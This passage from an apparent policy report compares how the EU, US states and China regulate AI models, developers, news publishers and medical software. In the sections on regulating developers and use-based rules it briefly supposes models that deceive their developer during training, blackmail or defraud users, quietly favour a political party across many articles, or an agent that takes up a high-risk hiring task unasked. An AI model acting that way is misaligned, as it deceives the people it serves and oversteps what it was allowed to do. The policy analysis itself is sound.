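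Deciding which computation to count is more difficult. Under the guidelines, a developer must include the computation it used to generate private synthetic data, even for examples it discarded. It can leave out safety testing and the training of a large "parent" model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. A small model can therefore have many of the abilities of a model trained with far more computation and still fall below the threshold.

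*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Each version had a different provision to keep the bill's threshold from going out of date. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The performance test would have covered capable models that needed less computation. The final version dropped that test and excluded models that cost $100 million or less to train, so that cheaper computing wouldn't bring ordinary models under the law. SB 53 has neither provision and relies on its revenue test instead.

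### Four products that strain the definitions

**A fine-tuned open-weight model.** Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and alter them. Suppose a hospital downloads a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it further on a billion tokens of old letters. By the formula above, the original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the hospital's took 4.2 × 10²⁰, which is 15,000 times fewer. The hospital would have to train on about five trillion tokens to reach one third of the original amount. If it didn't know that amount, the guidelines' fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations would apply, which is roughly 80 times what the hospital used.

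So the hospital doesn't become the provider of the model. The European Commission wants this result, and its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines name the party responsible for modifications that don't create a new model, so the model's documentation may never mention them.

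The test also assumes that a modification's importance depends on its size. That is a reasonable guess about general ability, but a short training run can weaken a model's refusals to give dangerous advice, which may matter more than a long run that teaches it Portuguese. The guidelines do treat the one-third figure as only an indication of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. A regulator that learned of a small but dangerous modification could apply that underlying test to it.

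Some products route queries among several models. To save money, the letter-writing software might send routine letters to a small model and complicated ones to a large model. The company that sells the software under its own name is the provider of the system, and each model has its own provider. Compute thresholds are poorly suited to this product. The guidelines add up the computation behind several models if a developer merges their weights into one, but a router leaves the weights separate. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would presumably all stay below the EU threshold, however capable they were together.

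If a rule permits one of the models and forbids another, the hospital can't comply unless the supplier tells it which one drafted each letter. Licensing the software company would avoid this problem, as would requiring a clinician to read every letter.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and an American cloud company runs the model on its own servers for European hospitals, openly and without altering it. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so the Chinese company is the provider. It would normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk.

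If the Chinese company has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others may distribute and use its model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider instead. That company then takes on the provider's legal duties, whether it is based inside or outside the EU. One sentence in the Chinese company's licence can be enough to exclude the EU.

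How a law restricting Chinese providers should define them depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. When a cloud company outside China runs a Chinese company's model, the cloud company holds the patient records, so there is little reason for a rule meant to keep records out of China to forbid this. But the model's behaviour comes from the Chinese company's training, so a rule meant to stop hidden bias or sabotage has to apply to the model wherever it runs.

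Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities. Everything its own provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. A model updated every week therefore remains one model in law, although the last version may behave quite differently from the first. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. A new pre-training run creates a new model in law, even if the company sells it under the same name.

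Under the rule for high-risk systems, a vendor that swaps a newer model into its recruitment software may need a new conformity assessment, depending on whether the original assessment provided for the swap.

Schnurr also describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates the scores in an update that it had planned and declared. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on, and may get worse at detecting when a patient deteriorates. The risk to patients has changed even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

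### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by making the law's application depend on the company, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated version is a new model. In their example, a statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, which could range from disclosure to something as intensive as nuclear regulation. A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and to report big decisions in between.

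They first argue that training computation is a weak measure of danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and from using extra computation when answering. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Training after the pre-training stage once used about 1% of the total computation, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20%.

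They also doubt that anyone can define training computation well. A definition must settle whether to count the computation used for synthetic data and for runs that crashed and restarted, and whether all later use counts if a model keeps learning after release. The Commission's guidelines, published 11 days after their paper, answered some of these questions, which suggests that they are tedious but possible to answer. But American states could answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

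Bullock and colleagues give the best reasons to keep compute thresholds anyway. Computation tends to rise with capability, others can verify it, and a developer can estimate it in advance. Spending is also a proxy, and arguably a cruder one. If a new technique lets a company build a dangerous model with little computation, the company will probably also spend little money, and the $1 billion test will miss the model too. The evidence about o1 weakens the case for compute thresholds but does little to show that a spending threshold would catch more dangerous models.

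Ball and Ramakrishnan's second argument, which doesn't depend on finding the dangerous model, is that some risks belong to the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. The company might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the harm would depend partly on the company's other systems and staff. A rule about individual models would miss many of these risks.

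I find this the most convincing part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case, but it supports duties on the company more than it supports a spending trigger. A law could apply to any developer that has trained a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and then regulate that developer's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this design and call it a sensible intermediate step. California's combined compute and revenue test is similar.

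The proposal also depends on the frontier having few companies and changing slowly. By its count, there are five to ten such companies in the United States. If both conditions hold, a regulator with little technical staff can get to know each company, and the legislature won't have to revise the trigger often. The proposal's own history of o1 gives some reason to doubt that they will. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model that used the same approach. If capable models spread to small firms and anyone can download them, the riskiest user may be someone who has never spent $1 billion.

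Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They argue that regulating the leading companies would still be necessary because new dangers are likely to appear there first. This is plausible for a danger such as deception during training, but regulating those companies offers little protection against a two-year-old model that helps someone make a pathogen.

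The last argument for a spending threshold is that it would be easier to administer. Legislators understand spending better than floating-point operations, and a company can adjust the size of one training run more easily than its total spending. A developer might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the limit, but courts already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and the split would be obvious with so few companies involved.

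Applying a spending test requires deciding which projects count. The sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with abilities comparable to typical human cognition, and a large technology company could argue for years about which of its projects that includes. Revenue, which California uses, is easier to read off a set of accounts, but it can miss a laboratory with rich investors and no customers, which a spending test would catch.

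A company's size is also a poor guide to the risk of any particular use of its model. A wrong dose in a letter is just as dangerous whether the software that wrote it came from a ten-person company or a very large one, and the large company's model may be used for low-risk work such as writing canteen menus. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation only for the novel risks of the most advanced systems, and leave room for rules on particular uses. The mismatch between size and risk would be a serious objection if entity-based regulation were meant to replace rules on medicine or hiring.

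Regulation may also protect the companies it regulates. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that large firms can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance while startups can't, so rules on building models leave consumers with fewer choices. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. His argument is much stronger against a rule that covers every developer than against one that starts at $1 billion a year, because that threshold puts the burden on the firms best able to bear it.

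A high threshold could still help large firms indirectly. Hospitals might treat government supervision as a seal of approval and buy only from supervised companies. A company approaching $1 billion might sell itself to a larger rival rather than build its own compliance department. Neither Perault nor Ball and Ramakrishnan offer data on the size of these effects.

### Regulating use instead

Perault would instead leave AI development unregulated and punish harmful uses. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no special regime for making hammers. The US didn't regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email either, but people who used them to break the law were still liable. Fraud and civil rights laws already apply when someone uses AI to break them, so governments may need better-trained prosecutors more than new statutes. An article in Tech Policy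 Press gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs how AI tools handle patient data.

The case is strongest where the harm depends on facts that the developer can't know. For example, a hospital knows that its software is drafting letters about chemotherapy, but the company that trained the model probably doesn't. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), says the maker of a model can't guarantee that it will never do harm, any more than the maker of a word processor can. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that testing before release can't anticipate what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

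But the hammer comparison fails for some of the harms that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. Unlike a hammer, a model might learn to deceive its developer while it is being made. If a model might also blackmail or defraud its user, it makes little sense for the law to place the duties on that user. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulators who address them one at a time will not keep up, at least for the more extreme risks (openparliament.ca).

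Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject the common assumption that use-based rules are lighter. The Texas bill HB 1709 would have required AI developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses as defined by federal rules, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for every covered use. An employer that used a language model to help draft a job description might have needed both documents. A compute or spending threshold burdens a handful of companies, whereas this bill could have reached a large share of Texas employers. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed the same framework.

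They add that the paperwork would require deployers to answer technical questions that AI experts struggle to answer. Companies would respond by leaving decisions about AI to senior management or by not adopting it. Drawing on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they argue that this would reduce AI's economic benefit, because most of the benefit of a general technology comes from many people trying it out in their own work.

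HB 1709 is easy to criticize, though, because it defined a decision so broadly. California's AB 3030 also regulates a use, but it requires very little of a clinic. The burden of a use-based law depends on how many uses it covers and what it requires for each. Ball and Ramakrishnan show that a careless use-based law can be very expensive, which doesn't mean that a narrow one has to be.

Use-based laws may be harder to apply to AI agents, because they usually assume that somebody chose the use. Schnurr considers a general assistant that has access to a company's internal systems and plans its own work. Without anyone asking, it begins to contribute to a high-risk task such as evaluating job candidates. The Act makes a company the provider if it changes the system's intended purpose, but here no person has changed it, and it's unclear whether the assistant's maker, the employer or nobody is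 responsible.

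## News and published text

Newspapers have long been responsible for what they print, whether a staff reporter, a freelancer or a news agency wrote it. The EU relies on this practice in Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. It is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

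The duty falls on the deployer, here the publisher, and is the same whichever model wrote the text. Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as AI-generated, but that duty doesn't depend on who the provider is either.

Like California's AB 3030, Article 50(4) doesn't require review. A website may publish any number of AI-written articles that nobody has read, as long as each one is labeled.

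### What counts as reviewing a text

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

A text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. "Public interest" covers politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The rule therefore applies to much more than newspapers. The Commission's examples include a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for a disease, a listed company's report to investors and a weather service's storm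 warning on social media.

The rule doesn't cover novels, most product descriptions, or news summaries that a chatbot writes for a single user. The chatbot exclusion leaves a sizeable gap, because someone who asks a chatbot for the news every morning may read far more unreviewed AI text than a newspaper subscriber does. However, the chatbot's provider must at least make clear that the user is dealing with AI.

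Text qualifies for the exemption through human review only if at least one person deliberately examines its substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Reviewers need knowledge of the subject and professional judgement, but they don't have to be journalists. For example, a public official can review a safety warning, and a company's compliance staff can review its sustainability report.

The alternative is editorial control, which means that an editor or similar body has and uses the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. The Commission lists several practices that satisfy neither test: checking spelling or grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automated review, and approving the text without engaging with its substance.

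Editorial control may be the easier test to meet. Human review must include fact-checking, but for editorial control, fact-checking is listed only as one of the grounds on which an editor might reject a text. The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes. The guidelines don't settle whether an editor-in-chief who rarely reads her newspaper's local pages has control over them. The newspaper could argue that she does, and a regulator could reply that she has never engaged with their substance.

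### One article from draft to publication

Suppose a regional newspaper in Belgium gives a language model the minutes of a town council meeting and asks for 500 words on the council's decision to close a swimming pool. The subject is public administration, so the rule will apply once the article is published on the paper's website. The draft doesn't need a label while it is only in the newsroom's internal system. The deployer is the newspaper, not the reporter who typed the prompt, because she works under its control.

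A sub-editor corrects the spelling and smooths two awkward sentences, but that doesn't count as review. Having a second AI system edit the draft and a human glance at the grammar wouldn't count either, since the Commission gives almost exactly that case as an example of what fails. If the paper published the article now, it would need a label that readers can see when they first come across it, not just a line in the website's terms of use.

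The reporter who covers the council then compares the draft with the minutes. The model has written that the closure will save €400,000 a year, but the minutes give that figure for three years. She corrects it, phones the councillor quoted in the draft, and sends the article to the news editor, who could still reject it. The article can run without a label because someone who knows the subject has examined the substance and checked the facts, and because the publishing company holds editorial responsibility and its name and contact details are easy to find on the website.

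At six o'clock the paper's software uses AI to cut the article to 200 words for its phone app, and nobody checks the result. Under the guidelines, text that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after sign-off counts as AI-generated again, and any substantive change voids the exemption. The short version therefore needs a label or, presumably, a fresh review. This strictness makes sense because a summary can easily omit "over three years" and bring back the error the reporter removed. An AI translation into Dutch or French is likewise exempt only if a human has reviewed the translation itself.

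The law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) sums up the rule on timing as "A human must have the last substantive word." The firm also reads the guidelines as requiring that the reviewer have enough time and information, though the Commission's passage on published text mentions neither.

If the paper omits a required label, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion could in theory pay €30 million, and a local news site with a turnover of €2 million could pay €60,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

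Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026. If the European Commission has judged a code adequate, authorities focus on whether signatories follow it and may reduce a fine in light of their efforts. Publishers that don't sign must show compliance another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission considers the code especially useful for organisations without journalistic standards of their own, such as a company publishing reports to investors.

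None of this guarantees an accurate article. The reporter could have missed the wrong figure, just as trained physicians missed many of the errors that researchers planted in their AI advice. The newspaper would still have complied with Article 50(4), and its readers wouldn't know that a model had written the first draft. The EU has in effect decided that readers don't need to know this once a competent person has checked the text. That is reasonable if readers mainly care about accuracy, but less reasonable if they want to support human reporters.

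### New York drops its review duty

New York's legislators began with a stricter rule. In July 2025 State Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025). It would have required news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created. Before publication, a human worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify the content would also have had to review anything that AI had created "in whole or in material part". The New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026) describes this person as "a human employee with editorial control".

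This was a true review requirement, because a publisher couldn't avoid it by adding a label. The bill would also have required employers to tell newsroom workers which AI tools they used and to get workers' consent before training AI on their work. It would have prohibited job losses or reduced hours resulting from the use of AI.

An amended version, also published by the New York State Senate, left out the review duty and the worker protections. It kept the label but gave no official the job of enforcing it. Under the New York State Senate's final text, the attorney general can subpoena evidence and ask a court for an injunction without showing that the missing label harmed anyone. A court can also impose penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The Senate passed this version 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads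 to Hochul for signature* (2026).

The final bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. US copyright requires a human author, so the exemption depends on who wrote an article rather than who checked it. If the Belgian reporter worked in Albany, checked every fact in the pool article and changed nothing, New York would probably require a label and the EU would not. If she thoroughly rewrote the draft in her own words without looking at the minutes, the EU would require a label and New York probably wouldn't. A legislator who worries mainly about false reports should prefer the EU's exemption.

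Fahy's own example supports the same conclusion. She told the Senate that soon after she introduced the bill, a website with no named directors or sources ran a clearly AI-generated story saying the bill had already passed. A label would have warned readers that a machine wrote the story, but anyone who looked up the bill before publication would have seen that the story was false. A site that hides its owners might well ignore a duty to label or a duty to review.

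### Signed, vetoed or waiting

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act. If she signs it, it will take effect 60 days later. As of 1 October, the bill was still awaiting her action, according to R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026). No decision appears to have been made public by early December.

Governor Hochul did veto a different AI bill in November, which is easy to confuse with the FAIR News Act. That bill would have required the owners, operators and licensees of generative AI systems to display a notice that the output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two of its sponsors proposed it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other legislators. The bill dealt with what a chatbot shows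 its users, whereas the FAIR News Act deals with what a news organisation publishes. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) includes it among 21 vetoes in a batch of 61 bills.

Hochul's objections to the accuracy bill could still matter for the FAIR News Act. She said the bill applied to all generative AI systems regardless of context, even for artistic work that nobody takes as fact, and that it might raise constitutional problems. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of news media includes entertainment programming. But in December 2025 she signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, and The Post-Journal took this as a sign that she would probably sign the news bill too.

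### The unions and their critics

Unions representing journalists, writers, directors and performers supported the bill throughout. When the legislature passed it, their coalition argued in the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) that the public must know whether a human or a computer produced the news. The Freelancers Union added that corporations shouldn't be able to replace journalists with AI out of public view.

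Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, makes a more practical argument in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Many newsrooms have published rules on how their staff may use AI, but they can change those rules at will and nobody can enforce them. He also points out that language models work with probabilities and can't tell fact from fiction as a reporter must. This second point supports the review duty that legislators removed more than the label they kept. A label may protect jobs, but only if readers avoid labelled articles or publishers fear that readers will.

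The main objection is that the First Amendment generally stops the government from forcing people to speak, as well as from silencing them. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. He cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a newspaper's editorial judgement about what to print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the advertising law is a poor precedent because commercial speech has less protection than news.

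Rottman argues that compelling newspapers to label their use of AI, even truthfully, forces them to take a position in a public controversy over AI in journalism, because they wouldn't have to disclose any other technology. This is debatable, since a label could tell readers that AI wrote an article without telling them what the newspaper thinks of AI.

Enforcement looks like the more serious problem. To decide whether AI "substantially" created an article, the attorney general has to find out how the newsroom made it. The president of the New York News Publishers Association warns that this lets an elected official investigate how journalists gather and report stories. The copyright exemption doesn't prevent this. Calvert thinks it could spare many partly AI-written stories from the label, but the attorney general could still investigate whether they qualify. A newspaper that had just criticised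 the attorney general would have good reason to fear a subpoena, even if it expected to win.

Rottman also fears that injunctions could halt publication. The bill authorises courts to restrain "any further violation", so a newspaper could presumably comply by adding the label and keeping the story. Such an order would still let a judge restrict how a newspaper publishes, and the attorney general wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been harmed.

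The bill doesn't define "substantially", and critics doubt that editors could apply it. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asks whether polishing grammar would be acceptable but using AI for research would not. Fahy told the Senate that spell-checking doesn't count, but that is the easiest case. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, predicts that newsrooms will label everything or give up AI, and that small ones will suffer most because they can't afford lawyers to assess the copyright status of each article. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* acknowledges that legislators removed the bill's "onerous provisions" but still opposes the bill.

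Restoring the review duty would not answer these objections. A state that required review would need to know who had read each article, what they had checked and whether they could have stopped its publication, which is more intrusive than asking whether AI wrote it. EU regulators have a similar problem, because they may have to decide whether a newspaper's fact-checking was good enough to earn the exemption. The problem is milder there because media companies can rely on their own professional standards, and a publisher that doesn't want to discuss its editing with a regulator can use the label instead.

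### Licensing models and publishers in China

China controls both the company that supplies the model and the company that publishes the news. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that builds an app on a model already on file generally completes a simpler registration. The regulator can decline a filing, so in practice filing is much like applying for a licence. The Measures also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and make the provider responsible for that output as if it had produced it itself.

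Separate Chinese rules from 2017 require a licence to provide news online about politics, the economy, diplomacy and other public affairs, whether on a website, in an app or through a social media account. Only news organisations, companies they control and bodies under the authorities' propaganda departments can get a licence for original reporting. A licensed publisher must have an editor-in-chief who is responsible for its content and a system for reviewing it. China therefore also requires review, but as a condition of being allowed to publish.

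| Rule | Can a publisher run the AI-written pool article if nobody has checked it? | If a reporter has checked it but rewritten nothing? | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(4) | Yes, with a label | Yes, without a label | Request information and fine the publisher |
| New York, 2025 bill | No | Yes, with a label | The bill had no enforcement section |
| New York, 2026 bill | Yes, with a label | Yes, with a label | Subpoena evidence, seek an injunction and penalties |
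| China | No, because a licensed publisher must review its content | Only with a news licence | Refuse or withdraw permission to publish news or offer the model |

The EU's rule protects readers from unchecked text that looks like ordinary journalism. New York's final bill protects readers' ability to tell human work from machine work, and also protects some newsroom jobs if readers care about the difference. China's rules can also stop fraud and careless publishing, but they mainly protect the state's control over political information. A blogger in China who carefully checked the pool article against the minutes would still need a licence to publish it as news. A licensed editor might check it just as carefully and then drop it because it embarrassed the council.

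A democratic government that licensed AI providers for news would gain some, but not all, of the power that China's government has over news. It could favour models whose summaries of politics it liked, and its choice would affect every publisher that used them. A newspaper would have little to challenge in court, because nobody would have banned a particular article. Fines and subpoenas can also intimidate the press, but each is directed at a specific publisher over a specific article, and a judge can examine it.

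A model could favour one party across thousands of articles without making an error that a reporter could fix in any of them, much as the hospital letters tell older patients slightly less. A review rule leaves this danger in place, while a restriction on providers or models might address it. But a newspaper or a university could look for that pattern without the government deciding which models may write the news.

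## Medicine and health insurance

A newspaper in Europe or America can use any language model, but a hospital has less freedom because the United States regulates medical AI in two ways. State laws mostly require a qualified human to check or make certain decisions, whatever software is involved. The federal government authorises individual software products for specific medical uses, but it exempts some products on the assumption that a clinician will check their output.

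### Messages and records

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required a disclaimer on AI-written messages unless a clinician has read and reviewed them. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter, stays on screen throughout an online chat or video, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. The state's medical boards can discipline doctors who break the rule.

The statute doesn't define "read and reviewed", so a hospital that thinks disclaimers alarm patients could claim the exemption by having a clinician skim each letter. In a live chat, nobody can realistically check each message before the patient sees it, so the disclaimer is the only practical option.

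Two laws from 2025 are stricter. Under Texas's SB 1188, practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Illinois forbids therapists to use an AI-generated treatment plan unless a licensed professional has reviewed and approved it. Illinois also bans AI from conducting therapy with clients directly, regardless of any review.

### Who can refuse to pay for treatment

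Health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment partly by judging whether it is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, also in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on this ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide medical necessity, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. This is a true review requirement because an insurer can't avoid it with a disclaimer.

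Suppose a doctor requests a scan of a patient's back. The insurer's software can gather the records, compare them with clinical guidelines and flag that the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy. A physician then has to read the request. If the notes show that the patient is losing feeling in one leg, she should approve the scan even if the software recommended denying it.

The ban names only decisions that go against the patient, which suggests that software can still approve requests by itself. Automating approvals is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, because wrongly approving a scan costs the insurer money, whereas wrongly refusing one can leave a patient disabled.

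SB 1120 also sets some requirements for the software. The software can't base a decision solely on data about groups of patients, regulators can inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance. The insurer must meet all of these requirements, whichever company supplied the software. The statute sets no minimum time for a decision, so it may do little to prevent rapid bulk denials like those Cigna's doctors were accused of signing.

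At least four other states passed related laws in 2025, with differences in wording that matter a good deal.

| Law | Rule on refusing care as medically unnecessary |
|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software can't deny, delay or modify care; a qualified professional must decide |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software can't deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI can't be the sole basis for a refusal |
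| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |
| Texas SB 815 | Automated systems can't make a refusal "wholly or partly" |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy. An insurer could have an employee add a brief reason of her own to each refusal and argue that the AI wasn't the sole basis, much as companies have tried to avoid Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions. Texas's wording is the strictest. Read literally, it could forbid a physician from refusing a request because software advised her to. Arizona's rule comes closest to describing good review, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a medical director hadn't used independent judgement.

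These laws also leave out many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

More state laws followed in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes legislatures moving from broad AI laws towards rules on coverage decisions. States considered more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of the year, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 by the end of July. These figures appear in Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) and come partly from the consultancy Manatt Health. An insurer working in many states could meet most of the coverage rules by having a physician decide every refusal from scratch, but AI would then save it much less money.

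### How the FDA authorises a product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker must usually get the agency's authorisation before selling it, unless the device is low-risk enough to be exempt. There are three main routes:

- Clearance, often called 510(k), is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It often requires no new clinical trial.
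- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk.
- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and requires the strongest evidence that they are safe and effective.

The FDA authorises each product for a stated use. In April 2018, for example, it authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with that damage, and photographs from one model of camera. The software's output is an instruction to a family doctor either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year, and no specialist has to look at the photographs.

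The FDA's announcement of the decision describes a study of 900 patients at ten clinics. The software identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild damage, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 89.5% of those who did not. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on how many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, but the FDA knew the rate before it decided. Under SB 1120, California gets no comparable error rate for the physicians who review insurance claims.

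Software changes are a problem for authorisation but not for a review requirement, because the FDA's evidence describes the version that the company tested. Traditionally, a company had to apply again after making a significant change, which discouraged it from fixing and improving its product.

Congress created a way around this in 2022, called a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application, and once the FDA has authorised it, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

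For example, the maker of a retinal scanner might plan to retrain its software on pictures from a second camera. The plan could require the new version to find at least 87% of the damaged eyes in a specified set of test images, and would allow the company to release it only if it passed. A version that also looked for glaucoma would need a new application, because that is a different use.

The FDA doesn't review most of these new versions before they reach patients. It tests one version, then relies on the company to follow a testing procedure that the agency has approved. This is close to the management rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe for food plants. As with conformity assessments in Europe, the company has a reason to anticipate as many changes as it can. A plan works well for a new camera or a yearly retraining, but it would be much harder to write one for replacing a product's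 language model with another company's, because nobody can yet list the new model's failures.

### When review replaces authorisation

Some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device at all. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in January 2026. Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria:

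1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend her to "rely primarily" on them.

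The 2026 guidance relaxes the third criterion. The previous version, from 2022, called for exempt software to offer a list of options and treated software that gave one specific answer as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

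For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends telling the clinician in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how its maker tested it. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because the clinician wouldn't have time to check the basis for its recommendations.

Two products that both advise a cardiologist to prescribe a blood thinner can be regulated differently. One analyses the patient's heart trace, so it is a device. The other reads the written record, finds a diagnosis of irregular heartbeat, and shows the guideline that recommends the drug. This second product can be exempt from device regulation, so its maker can sell it without showing the FDA how often it is wrong, and the cardiologist is expected to catch bad advice.

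The exemption therefore treats review as a substitute for product evaluation. This is reasonable up to a point, since doctors already consult textbooks and colleagues that no regulator has tested, and they remain responsible for what they prescribe. But the fourth criterion depends on whether the software makes review possible and on what its maker intends, not on whether clinicians catch its errors. The trained physicians who read flawed ChatGPT advice did worse even though they were free to consult other references.

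Language models make the criterion harder to apply because a model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer. The cardiologist can still open the cited guideline and judge whether the recommendation is right, but this doesn't show her how the software reached it. She also can't see what the model left out, such as a kidney problem recorded on page 40, unless she reads the record herself.

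Federal rules have required certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how they perform. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The government is therefore removing a source of information about how reliable these tools are, while its device policy depends partly on clinicians judging them.

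The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a clinician's decision would be unlikely to qualify, because nobody would review the basis for its recommendation. State law is also an obstacle, since only licensed people can prescribe. According to slides by the State of Utah, regulators have no category for systems that behave like supervised or semi-autonomous practitioners.

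### Utah's pilots

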